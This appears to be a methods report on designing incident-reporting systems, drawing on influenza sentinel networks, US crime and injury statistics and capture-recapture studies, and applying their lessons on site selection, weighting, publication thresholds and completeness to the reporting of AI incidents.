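Covering as many people as possible is not always the best aim. Scarpino and colleagues wanted a network that could predict weekly hospital admissions for influenza and pneumonia across Texas. They simulated one provider for each postal code and gave it the reporting pattern of a real Texas provider, including gaps that lasted weeks. They then built the network by adding, at each step, the provider whose reports most improved the prediction.

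Their networks predicted admissions better than the state's actual network, despite having far fewer providers, and better than networks of the same size that they had placed by maximal coverage. Only two of the first ten providers were in a major population centre. Influenza rises and falls almost together in Houston, Dallas, Austin and San Antonio, so once one of these cities is reporting, adding another provides little new information, and a provider in a remote district is more likely to help.

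Scarpino and colleagues also tested Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated influenza from search queries, by treating it as one more provider. On its own, it predicted admissions better than the state's 2008 network. Combining it with clinics, most of them outside the cities, gave the best results. Fairchild and colleagues were warier of the service because its figures could differ greatly from CDC's.

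The Texas method needs years of past data and can overfit them. Scarpino and colleagues designed networks using data up to 2007 and tested them on data from 2008. Predictions stopped improving at around 100 providers. The earlier data covered only 222 weeks, and with that many providers the model had begun to fit random variation in them.

Pei, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing respiratory virus surveillance networks using uncertainty propagation*, forecast influenza in places with no reports. Their model tracks how commuters spread infection between places, so a report from one state also improves the estimate for its neighbours. With real data from 35 US states over nine seasons, leaving out a single state's reports made the forecasts for that state only slightly worse. In simulated outbreaks across 3,108 counties, forecasts hardly improved further once 10% of counties were reporting.

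The best simple rule found was to choose counties with large populations relative to their neighbours, which spreads the sites across the country instead of clustering them around a few big cities. The 10% figure probably makes the method look better than it is, because the same transmission model generated both the outbreaks and the county forecasts.

A surveillance network can predict overall influenza activity well and still miss the people most at risk. Scarpino, Scott and colleagues (2020), in *Socioeconomic bias in influenza surveillance*, found that US surveillance data represented better-off groups much more closely and performed poorly for the communities at greatest risk. Fairchild and colleagues acknowledge that their placement methods ignore demographics and may leave sparsely populated areas uncovered.

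### Japan's standard and what prefectures would need

Japan long had one of the densest influenza surveillance networks in the world, with about 5,000 sites. It set the number of sites in each local health centre's area by population. Areas with at least 75,000 people had three paediatric sites plus one for every further 50,000. Areas with at least 125,000 people had three internal medicine sites plus one for every further 100,000. Areas below a threshold had one or two sites of that type. An area of 325,000 people therefore had eight paediatric and five internal medicine sites.

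The formula was used to spot local epidemics and estimate the national total. It worked well for the national total, with a standard error below 5%. Hashimoto and colleagues asked how many sites Japan would need to reliably estimate a total for each of its 47 prefectures. They took the average number of patients per site and the variation between sites from 116 epidemics, each of which was one prefecture's influenza season between 2007 and 2010. They aimed for a standard error below 10% in three-quarters of such epidemics.

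The number of sites needed was 6,669, compared with 5,001 under the formula. The paper's abstract gives 6,669 as the present number, but its tables show it is the number needed. In 32 prefectures, the existing standard would have missed the 10% target in more than three-quarters of epidemics. Meeting the 10% target in only half of epidemics would take 6,112 sites, and meeting it in 90% would take 7,650. A standard error of 5% would require more than 10,000 sites, which Hashimoto and colleagues considered infeasible.

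All the extra sites would go to the smaller prefectures. The tables add up to the following totals for Tokyo and for Tottori, the least populous prefecture.

| | Tokyo | Tottori |
|---|---|---|
| Population (approximate) | 13 million | 600,000 |
| Medical institutions of the relevant types | 7,616 | 395 |
| Sites under the formula | 441 | 27 |
| Sites needed for a prefectural total | 441 | 82 |
| Sites needed, as a share of institutions | 6% | 21% |
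| Sites needed per million people | 34 | 137 |

Tottori needs only a fifth as many sites as Tokyo, but four times as many per head. This follows from the sampling rule that precision depends on the number of sites and hardly at all on the fraction of clinics sampled. A standard set per head of population gives Tokyo enough sites for its own estimate but gives Tottori only a third of the sites it needs.

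The calculation assumes that prefectures pick sites at random. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that recruitment is partly voluntary and that nobody has adequately measured the resulting bias. If busier clinics are more willing to take part, 82 sites in Tottori would give a precise total that is too high. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest checking for this bias by counting every patient at every institution in a few areas.

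### Japan's cut in 2025

Japan has since moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025 it began counting all acute respiratory infections at its sentinel sites and lowered the standard from about 5,000 sites to about 3,000. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's planning paper *急性呼吸器感染症（ARI）サーベイランスに係る具体的な方針について* (2024) sets out the new formula. The same area of 325,000 people now has four paediatric and three internal medicine sites, a total of seven instead of 13. Nationally, the old formula gives 4,653 sites and the new one gives 2,976.

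The ministry's reasons were mostly practical. Mergers had reduced the number of health centres from 663 in 1999 to 468 in 2023, and populations had shrunk, so the old formula spread sites unevenly. Ageing doctors were giving up reporting, and other clinics declined because of the workload. Only about half of the roughly 500 sites that were also supposed to send specimens did so. The ministry also compared Japan with other countries. Japan would have about 1,000 sites at Germany's density, about 1,100 at the US density and about 5,100 at New Zealand's.

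Before the network was cut, Takahashi (2024), in *急性呼吸器感染症サーベイランスの実施に向けた研究結果*, simulated the smaller network using actual influenza reports from three recent years. The national figures were almost the same, but prefectural figures depended on which clinics each prefecture kept. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare states in its *急性呼吸器感染症サーベイランス実施に向けた準備に係る Q&A* (2025) that it has no plans to test the effect on individual health centre areas, and that each prefecture may set its own number of sites.

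Prefectures used that freedom. Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *COVID-19 Situation Report* (2025) still lists 419 sites in May, close to the old standard. Osaka City's *感染症発生動向調査* (2025) gives total national influenza cases and cases per site, and dividing the first by the second gives the number of sites that reported. That number fell from about 4,900 in March to about 3,870 in mid-April, and was about 3,850 in December, based on later tables from Osaka City. The network therefore shrank by about a fifth, rather than the two-fifths the new standard implied.

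Iwate, a rural northern prefecture, made a larger cut, from 62 sites to 44, according to Iwate Prefecture's *感染症発生情報の変更*. Hashimoto and colleagues had calculated that it needed 102. The prefecture also suspended its influenza alerts while national officials checked whether the thresholds still worked, because alerts depend on the average number of patients per site, which can change when some sites leave. *Deploying digital health data to optimize influenza surveillance (2018)* found in US data that systems that kept the same reporting locations across seasons gave robust estimates, which is a reason to avoid such changes where possible.

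The cut doesn't refute Hashimoto and colleagues, who found that the existing figures were mostly not precise enough for individual prefectures. Takahashi tested whether a smaller network would reproduce those figures, and found that it did nationally. Even after the cut, Japan's standard works out at about 24 sites per million people, compared with four under the US guideline.

### What fails to carry over to AI

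None of these numbers can serve as a target for AI incident reporting, because they depend on how influenza behaves. Influenza returns every winter, and that regular rise and fall allowed two sites in Iowa to track the whole state. AI incidents have no season and may jump when a company releases a new model or when a new use becomes popular, and a regulator has no series of comparable past years on which to test a network. The Texas method would be hard to apply, since AI models can change several times within the 222 weeks that Scarpino and colleagues used.

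AI incidents are also much rarer than influenza cases. In the Japanese data, a typical hospital paediatric department saw 262 influenza patients in a season. Chance alone would make sites of that size differ by only about 6%, so nearly all of the 79% variation that Hashimoto and colleagues found reflects real differences between hospitals. For hospitals with one reportable AI incident every two years, chance alone would produce a variation of 141% in the yearly count. The Iowa results suggest that small numbers also make timing harder to track, since the number of sites needed for a correlation of 0.9 tripled when the records shrank from two million to 30,000.

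Japan uses sentinel sites for diseases with so many patients that a full count is unnecessary, under the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *感染症発生動向調査について*. It requires a full count when cases are too few for sentinel sites to show an accurate trend, or when officials must act on each case to stop the disease spreading. Serious AI incidents are also too few for sentinel sites to show an accurate trend, and they often meet something like the second condition, if a regulator has to get a faulty system withdrawn.

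Sites chosen because they track common events well may be a poor choice for detecting rare ones. Scarpino and colleagues warn that sparse networks like theirs may not be suitable for detecting new pandemic strains. They cite a study from Beijing in which large hospitals gave the best information on seasonal influenza, while smaller provincial hospitals were more useful for monitoring H5N1 bird flu.

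Influenza and AI incidents differ most in how the harm spreads. Influenza takes time to travel, so reports from one town can warn the next. A faulty update to an AI model can reach every hospital that uses the model on the same day. One attentive hospital may then be enough to raise the alarm, but there may be no region affected early enough to warn the others. Hospitals that use the same model also tend to have incidents at the same time, while a hospital that uses a different model may have none, so the Japanese calculation would need a design effect to allow for this clustering.

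A regulator could still borrow the maximal coverage model by counting a hospital as covered when a chosen site uses the same AI product, rather than when a site is nearby. Suppose that 60 of 100 hospitals read scans with product A, 30 with B and 10 with C. The regulator should choose a user of A first, then a user of B, then a user of C, and these three sites would cover every product. Ten hospitals drawn at random would have a 33% chance of including no user of C.

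Covering a product makes detection possible but does not guarantee it. If each hospital independently has a 10% chance of reporting a given fault, A and B have enough users for a 95% chance of at least one report, but C does not. The regulator would also need to know which hospital uses which product, much as the planners in Iowa needed a map of where people live.

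## Official statistics: crime and injury counts from partial reporting

An influenza agency can decide how many clinics it wants before any reports arrive, but the FBI, which compiles US crime statistics, depends on whichever of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies choose to send data. Because of a change of reporting system in 2021, it received data from agencies serving only about 65% of the population. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which monitors injuries from products such as lawn mowers, instead estimates national totals from the records of a random sample of about 100 hospitals that it selected.

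### A sample of 400 police agencies

The FBI's older Summary Reporting System collected monthly totals for ten categories of crime. If an incident involved several crimes, police counted only the most serious. The National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), which began in 1989, collects a record of each incident, with up to ten offences and details of victims, offenders and weapons. Many police agencies need new software to produce these records. The Congressional Research Service's *NIBRS Participation Rates and Federal Crime Data Quality* (2022) cites an initial estimate of $130,000 to $200,000 for Anderson, South Carolina, which has about 100 police officers.

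In 2010, only about 25% of agencies were sending incident-based data, too few for national figures, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the Justice Department's statistical office. The agencies that had switched were also unrepresentative of the country. Berzofsky (2020), in *Blending Administrative Data with a Probability Sample of Nonparticipants*, notes that even in 2018, when about 8,000 agencies had switched, they were concentrated in less populated states.

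The bureau calculated that it could produce national estimates if a sample of 400 of the other 13,500 or so agencies switched and joined those already reporting. The sample included all 72 non-reporting agencies with at least 750 officers. The bureau drew the other 328 at random from groups defined by type and size of agency. The agencies already reporting would represent only themselves, and each of the 328 would represent about 41 agencies on average, including itself.

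Nobody found out how well this would have worked. In December 2015, the FBI announced that every agency would have to use the new system by January 2021, according to the Council on Criminal Justice, a research organisation, which expanded the task from converting 400 agencies to converting all of them. By 2020, only 167 of the 400 had switched, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' 2022 webinar *Establishing New Methods for Estimating Crime in the U.S.*

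Meanwhile, thousands of agencies outside the sample had joined, and statisticians had to decide how to use their data. Berzofsky compares three options. If the late joiners represent only themselves and the random sample represents all the agencies still missing, the bias should be smallest but the estimates vary most. If all reporting agencies help represent the missing ones, the estimates vary least but the risk of bias is greatest. If only the sample and the late joiners represent the missing agencies, the results fall in between, since both groups come from the same pool of former non-reporters. AI regulators would face the same choice if volunteers joined a scheme that began with a random sample.

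### The gap in 2021

Until 1 January 2021, the FBI converted incident-based reports into summary totals and added them to the totals other agencies submitted, so the national count covered about 97% of the population. The FBI retired the summary system on that date, and agencies that hadn't switched to incident-based reporting could no longer contribute.

| Data year | Agencies sending incident-based data | Share of agencies | Share of population |
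|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 10,600 | 54% | 57% |
| 2021 | 11,818 | 62% | 65% |
| 2022 | 13,624 | 72% | 79% |
| 2023 | 14,039 | 73% | 83% |
| 2024 | 14,601 | 76% | 87% |
| 2025 | 15,099 | 77% | 90% |

The share of the population covered depends mostly on the largest agencies, and the police departments of New York and Los Angeles were both missing in 2021. Of the 72 large agencies in the sample, the bureau expected 40 to provide a full year of data for 2021, 13 to provide six to eleven months, and eight to provide one to four. It did not expect data from the other 11.

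The gaps also varied by region. In 2020, agencies serving 74% of the Northeast's population were not sending incident-based data, compared with about 30% in the South. A national average of the reporting agencies would therefore have described the South much better than the Northeast.

The FBI withheld most of its quarterly figures for 2021 because participation was below its 60% threshold. By its count for that release, 53% of agencies had sent data. It later resumed accepting summary reports, starting with the 2022 data year. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), agencies using either system covered 96.2% of the population in 2025, almost as much as before the change.

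The break is still visible in the long-run series. The estimated robbery rate was 71.2 per 100,000 people in 2020, 56.3 in 2021 and 67.2 in 2022. Taken at face value, these figures imply that robbery fell by 21% and then rose by 19%. The murder rate barely moved over the same years, from 6.6 to 6.5 and back to 6.6. A plausible reason is that robbery is more concentrated in the big cities that were missing. The FBI now labels its 2021 estimates "below a statistically acceptable level to be nationally representative" and not comparable with other years.

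### Filling in missing months and agencies

*NIBRS Estimation and Extract File Creation Methodology Report*, by Berzofsky, Liao and colleagues (2025), describes how statisticians now produce national and local estimates from the incomplete data. They first look for months in which an agency sent no data or suspiciously few incidents. An algorithm compares each month's total with the agency's other months, and the statisticians treat extremely low totals as missing. An agency with fewer than three usable months counts as a non-reporter for the whole year.

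In the remaining reports, the statisticians fill in any missing values for a person's age, race or sex, and for the relationship between victim and offender. Sometimes the value is recorded elsewhere in the same report, as when police have arrested the offender and noted their age. Otherwise, the statisticians copy the value from a similar incident.

If an agency has between three and eleven months of usable data, statisticians fill in the other months with incidents copied from a donor agency. A model predicts each agency's annual number of incidents from characteristics such as its type and the population it serves, and the statisticians pick a donor at random from the agencies with the closest predictions. For example, a town that reported from January to September might receive the October, November and December incidents of a town of similar size. Copying whole incidents keeps realistic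 combinations of victims, weapons and places, which a simple adjustment to the total would not provide.

Agencies that count as non-reporters need a different remedy, which is weighting. A weight of 3 means that each incident an agency reports counts three times, once for itself and twice for incidents elsewhere. The statisticians set these weights by calibration. They divide agencies into 15 groups, such as cities of 50,000 to 99,999 people, and choose weights that satisfy

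Σ wᵢxᵢ over reporting agencies = Σ xᵢ over all agencies

Here *w* is an agency's weight and *x* is its count of a crime in the older summary format. Suppose a group contains ten cities, and their summary totals add up to 1,200 robberies. Six of the cities send incident-based reports, covering 600 robberies. Calibration gives these six cities an average weight of 2 (weighted by robberies), so that their weighted robberies add up to 1,200. If 30% of the 600 involved a gun, the estimate for all ten cities is 360 gun robberies. In practice the weights have to match totals for murder, burglary and several other crimes at the same time.

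The total of 1,200 comes from the old system, and the detail comes from the new one, on the assumption that guns are as common in the four missing cities as in the other six. The method needs a simple count that covers nearly everyone, which seriously limits its use elsewhere. Even the FBI lacked such a count for 2021, when agencies serving about a third of the population had no way to submit a current total. The statisticians estimate missing totals from an agency's own past data or from similar agencies.

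Coverage also varies so much between states that Berzofsky and colleagues calculate separate weights for the nation, the regions, the states and smaller areas. They sort each state's agencies into four groups instead of 15, because finer groups would often contain too few reporting agencies. The state estimates therefore may not add up to the national one.

### Measuring the error and withholding weak figures

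An ordinary confidence interval reflects only the chance involved in drawing a sample. Police agencies that switch early are not a random sample, so Berzofsky and colleagues add a term for bias:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

The square root of this total, the root mean squared error (RMSE), replaces the standard error. If the standard error is 5% of an estimate and the bias is 12%, the RMSE is 13%, and the 95% confidence interval widens from about ±10% to ±25%.

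Nobody knows the true bias, so the statisticians estimate it by calculating each figure a second way. They fill in the missing agencies' data using population characteristics, such as age and poverty, and compare the result with the weighted estimate. A large difference suggests that at least one of the methods is wrong. A small difference is weaker evidence that both are right, because they could be wrong in the same direction.

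Comparing the estimates with the summary totals gives some idea of how much coverage matters. For 2023, most of the weighted national estimates for major crimes were within 10% of those totals. The murder estimate was 0.65% too low in one judicial district with 91.9% population coverage and about 48% too high in another with 60.3% coverage.

The decision to publish depends on population coverage, the RMSE and whether any "must-have" agency is missing. For a state or region, a must-have agency is one that serves at least 10% of the population. For a metropolitan area, it is the police agency of a principal city.

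| Situation in the area | Decision |
|---|---|
| Coverage below 80%, and the RMSE is at least 30% of the estimate | Withhold the estimate |
| Coverage below 80%, and the estimate is zero | Withhold the estimate |
| Coverage below 80%, and at least 75% of key estimates fail the 30% test | Withhold all estimates for the area |
| A must-have agency is missing | Withhold all estimates for the area |
| Coverage above 80%, and no must-have agency is missing | Publish all estimates, whatever the RMSE |

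Suppose a state's estimate is 1,000 robberies with an RMSE of 350. The FBI and the Bureau of Justice Statistics would withhold it at 70% coverage but publish it at 85% if every must-have agency reported, even though the 95% confidence interval would run from about 314 to 1,686. Under the must-have rule, a state would have no published estimates if a single city with 12% of its population failed to report, even though its coverage would be 88%.

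The 80% line is a convention. In the Bureau of Justice Statistics webinar, Berzofsky used it to list states with good coverage and called it "an arbitrary number on my part". About 30 states were expected to reach it for 2021. The Congressional Research Service reported in May 2022 that the FBI would withhold estimates for every state below 80%. The present rule is more lenient and allows an estimate for a state with lower coverage if the estimate's error is small enough.

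### The hospital sample

CPSC uses its National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) to estimate how many people US emergency departments treat for injuries associated with consumer products. It draws the sample from hospitals with at least six beds and an emergency department. CPSC groups these hospitals by emergency department size and location, with a separate group for children's hospitals, and selects some from each group. CPSC's *NEISS Frequently Asked Questions* gives the intended sample size as about 100 of more than 5,000 hospitals.

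A coordinator goes through each day's emergency records, picks out the relevant injuries, and enters a product code and a short account of what happened, according to *Modernization or Misstep* (Griffin, 2026), an article for the Consumer Federation of America. The hospital's doctors therefore don't have to decide whether an injury deserves a report. This search still misses cases. In a pilot that covered all kinds of injury, researchers checked six hospitals and found 593 cases, of which the coders had found 490, or 83%, according to CDC's *Research Update*.

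Each case has a weight, and the weighted cases add up to the national estimate. CPSC gives the example of 100,000 injuries with a CV of 9%, which here means the standard error rate. The 95% confidence interval is 82,360 to 117,640. CPSC considers an estimate unstable if any of the following is true:

- it is below 1,200 injuries
- it comes from fewer than 20 cases
- its CV is above 33%

The CPSC website doesn't return unstable estimates. CDC used an extended version of the system to cover all injuries, and it applied the same first two limits but lowered the third to 30%, according to its *Nonfatal Injury Data*. The limit of 20 cases is consistent with the earlier arithmetic for rare events, because chance alone gives a count of 20 a standard error of about 22%.

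NEISS is a good argument for designed samples. With about 100 hospitals, 2% of the total, it can produce a national estimate of a common injury with a calculable sampling error. The FBI had data from 62% of police agencies in 2021 and now considers the resulting national estimates unacceptable. The comparison is a little unfair to the FBI, which also has to describe states and cities, while NEISS provides only national figures. But for a national total, how reporters came to be included mattered more than how many there were.

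However, a designed sample needs maintenance. CPSC drew the previous sample in 1997 and began to redesign it in 2019. CDC's *About Nonfatal Injury Data* shows that the all-injury version had 56 hospitals in 2021 and 79 in 2022, against a goal of 100. CDC advised against using this version to estimate how common firearm injuries were. These injuries cluster geographically, so an estimate can change when a few hospitals join or leave. The all-injury version shut down in 2025 amid staff and budget cuts, according to Griffin.

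The product-injury system is still running, but with roughly 70 hospitals and none in 14 states, as CPSC (2026) acknowledged when it announced a replacement called NEISS-R. CPSC also acknowledged that the old system was poor at spotting rare and fast-emerging hazards. For example, if a new product injured 50 people across the country, and they were spread evenly over 5,000 hospitals, the 70 hospitals would together treat 0.7 of them on average, with a 50% chance of treating none.

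NEISS-R will collect electronic health records from hospitals in all 50 states, and CPSC expects it to be fully in effect by the start of 2027. *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records* (Seitz, Rosenfeld and Tahir, 2026) reported that CPSC wanted at least 100 hospitals to start sending data by the end of 2026. It also reported that CPSC was pressing hospitals to give a contractor identifiable records of all emergency patients, and that the contractor had described participation as mandatory. Route Fifty's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026) reported that CPSC had softened its demand in August. A September letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026) quotes CPSC's new position that the system "will remain a voluntary program" and accuses CPSC of skipping the public notice and comment that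 the law requires before an agency collects data from ten or more organisations.

The dispute could affect the statistics as well as privacy. If many hospitals refuse, those that remain may differ from the rest, and the sample gradually becomes self-selected instead of random. CPSC's announcement describes the new sample as more geographically balanced but doesn't explain how it will select the hospitals. The change from human coders to electronic records could also break the injury series in 2027, much as the FBI's change broke the crime series in 2021. CPSC could measure the difference by running both methods in the same hospitals for a year.

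### Applying these methods to AI incidents

AI regulators could likewise require every company above a certain level of AI use to report its number of incidents each year, even if it is zero, and a random sample of those companies to submit a full account of each incident. The counts would provide the benchmark needed for calibration, at far less cost than detailed reports from every company. If the regulator later changed the reporting form or the definition of an incident, it could keep collecting the old count until the new system had similar coverage. The FBI had to reopen its old system because it had not done this.

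Filling gaps with data from donors could work for hospitals or banks, where a regulator can find many similar organisations. It would work poorly for a missing AI developer, as the earlier example of three developers showed. The must-have rule would suit developers better. If a developer with more than, say, 10% of a country's AI use didn't report, the regulator would publish no national total. The regulator would also have to keep any copied incidents out of the public register, since they didn't happen at the organisation the statisticians assigned them to.

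Applying a 10% or 80% rule requires a reliable measure of use. Crime statisticians can use population as their measure because every home and business in the United States falls under at least one police agency with general responsibility for the area. They assign each resident to a single agency, for example by subtracting a city's population from the county sheriff's total. With AI, the developer of the model, the company that built the product and the employer that bought it could all count the same conversation. A regulator would have to decide which of them counts it before calculating coverage.

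The regulator should also set its publication thresholds before the first reports arrive. Otherwise, a company that looks bad in the figures can argue that they are too uncertain to publish, and an agency that wants to show progress can overlook the same uncertainty. The rule on zeros would be especially useful, because an estimate of no serious incidents from companies with half of all AI use is weak evidence about the other half. The thresholds should apply only to estimates, though. Fifteen reports of the same dangerous fault would be too few for a national estimate under CPSC's limits, but more than enough reason to investigate.

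## Completeness studies: checking reports against an independent count

Weighting and random sampling can make up for sites that don't report, but not for incidents that a reporting site leaves out, because both methods rely on the submitted reports being complete. Measuring case completeness requires a count of incidents that doesn't depend on the reports.

The most direct way to check completeness is a record review. Researchers draw a random sample of records, such as patient files, look for reportable incidents, and count how many the staff had reported. The check of six US hospitals that found 83% completeness for injury coding used a similar method. A record review misses anything the records don't mention. A reviewer won't learn that an AI tool suggested a dose, for example, if the doctor never wrote that down.

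Linkage compares the reports with another register, case by case. It doesn't count incidents missing from both registers, so it tends to make reporting look more complete than it is. Comparing only the totals is worse, because errors can cancel out. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) cites a study of tuberculosis deaths in Norway in which two registers gave similar totals. Judged against the tuberculosis register, the death register had missed a third of the deaths and wrongly included about as many others.

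Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. Carl Georg Johannes Petersen first tried it in the 1890s to estimate the number of plaice in a Danish fjord. The method's weakness is that the estimate depends on how the lists are related, which may not be clear from the lists themselves.

### Estimating the incidents on neither list

Suppose companies report 120 AI incidents to a regulator in one year, a consumer organisation collects 80, and 30 incidents are on both lists. The companies therefore reported 30 of the 80 incidents that the consumer organisation knows about, or 37.5%. If they reported the same share of all incidents, their 120 reports are 37.5% of the total, which makes the total 320. The usual formula gives the same answer:

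total = first list × second list / overlap = 120 × 80 / 30 = 320

The two lists contain 170 distinct incidents (120 + 80 − 30), about 53% of the estimated total. The other 150 are on neither list. The estimate is rough because only 30 incidents appear on both lists. A version of the formula that corrects for bias in small samples gives 315, with a 95% confidence interval of about 241 to 389.

### What the formula assumes

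The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Lists that draw on the same sources break this assumption. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen and 200 of them reach the news. One database picks up 60% of the incidents in the news and another picks up 40%, so they hold 120 and 80 incidents, as before. But they share about 48 (200 × 0.6 × 0.4), so the formula gives a total of 200, which is the number of incidents that reached the news. The two databases together would appear to hold 76% of all incidents, when they hold 15%.

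Researchers describe this dependence with an odds ratio, which is the odds that an incident on the second list is also on the first, divided by the odds that an incident not on the second list is on the first. Independent lists have an odds ratio of 1. To allow for dependence, researchers multiply the estimated number of incidents on neither list by the odds ratio. In the first example, an odds ratio of 3 would raise that number from 150 to 450 and the total to 620, so the 170 known incidents would be 27% of the total. The odds ratio can also be below 1, for instance if companies that have told one agency feel no need to tell another. In that case, assuming independence gives a total that is too high.

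Every incident should also have the same chance of getting onto a list. A fatal crash is likely to be on both lists and bad tax advice on neither, so the overlap consists mostly of serious cases and the estimate leaves out many minor ones. Estimating the numbers of serious and minor incidents separately reduces this problem.

Matching has to be correct too. If staff fail to match 10 of the 30 shared incidents, the estimate rises from 320 to 480. If they wrongly match 10 extra pairs, it falls to 240.

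Finally, the population has to be closed, meaning both lists cover the same place, period and kind of incident. If 20 of the consumer organisation's 80 cases are near misses that companies never had to report, including them makes the companies look less diligent than they are, and removing them lowers the estimate to 240.

### Workplace injuries in six US states

US employers report injuries to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which surveys a sample of workplaces every year, and separately to state compensation systems, which keep records of injured workers' claims. *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (Boden and Ozonoff, 2008) linked the two sources for six states from 1998 to 2001.

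Much of the work went into making the lists comparable. Boden and Ozonoff kept only injuries that caused more than three days of missed work (more than seven in New Mexico), because some states don't record shorter absences. They treated two records as the same injury if eight details matched, such as the worker's last name, the date of injury and the employer's address. This rule produced 90–95% of the matches, and software and two human coders found the rest. The survey samples individual workplaces, while compensation records usually name only the company. If a restaurant chain has ten branches and the survey covers three, claims from the other seven would look like injuries the survey missed. Boden and Ozonoff corrected for this using the share of each company's employment that was at the surveyed workplaces.

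In Minnesota, compensation records contained 112,251 injuries and the survey 117,154, after weighting for the sample. Of these, 75,916 appeared in both, which gives an estimated total of about 173,000 injuries, including nearly 20,000 that appeared in neither. The table shows the results for all six states, adjusted for factors such as industry and type of injury.

| State | In compensation records | In the survey | In either | In either, if the odds ratio is 5 |
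|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 93% | 55% | 96% | 86% |
| West Virginia | 91% | 76% | 97% | 90% |
| Oregon | 77% | 56% | 88% | 68% |
| Wisconsin | 75% | 65% | 92% | 74% |
| New Mexico | 67% | 51% | 84% | 57% |
| Minnesota | 65% | 68% | 87% | 67% |

All but the last column assume that the lists are independent, which Boden and Ozonoff think is unlikely. The same employee may fill in the survey and handle compensation claims, and an injury that the worker never mentions to a supervisor will rarely reach either list. Boden and Ozonoff therefore treat the estimates that assume independence as minimums. Compensation systems in the six states missed more than 180,000 injuries if the lists are independent, and more than 450,000 if the odds ratio between them is 5.

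The true odds ratio cannot be calculated from two lists. The lists provide three numbers: the cases on the first list only, on the second only, and on both. But there are four unknowns: the total number of cases, the completeness of each list, and the dependence between the lists. An outside survey can help show which odds ratio is plausible. A survey of Oregon residents suggested that workers had reported 61% of injuries in 2002 to the compensation system. Boden and Ozonoff estimated 77% for Oregon assuming independent lists, and 61% assuming an odds ratio of 5. The comparison is imperfect because the residents' survey included minor injuries, which workers are less likely to report.

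In a sequel also titled *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, Boden used California data for 2007 and 2008 to test how much each assumption matters. The employer survey captured between 42.4% and 49.0% of injuries, depending on how he handled disability claims with no recorded time off and companies with several workplaces. Compensation records captured about 77%. Adding 10% more matches raised the survey's figure by less than two percentage points. Assuming an odds ratio of 3 between the two sources lowered the survey's figure by about nine points and the compensation records' figure by 14 to 16. The 95% confidence interval for the total number of injuries was only about 1.3% either side of the estimate because it allowed only for sampling error.

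Completeness can also differ between groups of workers. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* estimated that 22.6% of injuries to workers in precarious jobs were on neither of two registers, compared with 15% for workers in standard jobs. Comparing reported injury rates would therefore make precarious work look safer than it is. AI incident reports could have the same flaw if, for example, contractors hesitate to report failures that employees would report.

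### Adding more lists

An estimate made from two registers can be tested against other records. In Norway, the Labour Inspection Authority recorded 171 deaths from work injuries between 2000 and 2003, and the national death register recorded 141. Ninety-eight deaths appeared in both, and Gjertsen and colleagues used this overlap to estimate a total of 246. The two registers contained 214 distinct deaths, 32 fewer than the estimate. The researchers found exactly 32 more in public compensation records and insurers' records.

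The match is impressive but partly luck. Pairing the Labour Inspection Authority's list with the compensation records gave an estimate of 265. The count of 246 is also a minimum, because a death that led to no report, no claim and no mention of work on the death certificate would be missing from all four registers. The official list therefore had at most 70% of the deaths, in a country with mandatory reporting and a national identification number that makes matching easy.

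With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate some of the dependence between them. Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, used reports from international organisations, governments, charities and the media. Their model sorts incidents into groups that share a typical death toll and a typical chance of being reported by each source. They estimated that the public record contains between 53% and 72% of deadly incidents since 2014, and that small incidents were the most likely to be missing.

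Zens and Sigman's four lists all came from one database, whose staff noted where they had learned of each incident. If the staff heard about a shipwreck from a UN agency, they may not have also recorded a newspaper story about it. A source missing from an incident's record may therefore still have reported the incident. An AI incident database that lists several articles under each incident would pose the same problem. Because of this problem, Zens and Sigman limit their claim to incidents missing from the database they used.

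### Making one list a random sample

A regulator can guarantee independence by drawing one of the lists at random. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, call this an "anchor stream". Their example is breast cancer recurrence among patients in Atlanta. Hospitals already reported some recurrences, and reviewers checked the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients for others. The existing reports don't need to be representative, because the random draw doesn't depend on which patients are in them.

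For an AI example, suppose a hospital has used AI to read 10,000 scans and staff have reported incidents in 120 of them. An auditor reviews 1,000 scans at random and finds 30 incidents, of which staff had reported 12. The sample includes 988 of the 9,880 scans without a report, or one in ten, so each of the 18 unreported incidents stands for ten:

total = 120 + 18 × (9,880 / 988) = 300

Staff therefore reported 40% of the incidents. The random sample alone would give the same total (3% of 10,000), but with a standard error of about 51. Counting the 120 known incidents directly and using the sample only for the rest lowers the standard error to about 40.

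*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the random sample after voluntary reporting has closed, so that the sampling can't influence who reports. In an AI audit, this would mean staff don't know in advance which records the auditor will read. The method also assumes that reviewers recognise every incident in the records they sample. If they miss half of the unreported incidents, the estimate in the example falls to 210 and the hospital's reporting looks much more complete than it is.

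### Detection inside AI companies

A company can report only the incidents it knows about. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has the best numbers on how AI companies learn of them. It analysed Microsoft's internal incident tickets from June 2020 to February 2024, including hundreds of thousands about generative AI services such as Azure OpenAI.

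| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents reported by automated monitors | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents they reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |

The people were engineers and customers. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to nearly half of the generative AI services still being in development or preview, and to many of the monitors being adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Monitors can easily detect that a server has stopped responding, but users were often the ones who noticed that a model's answers had become poor.

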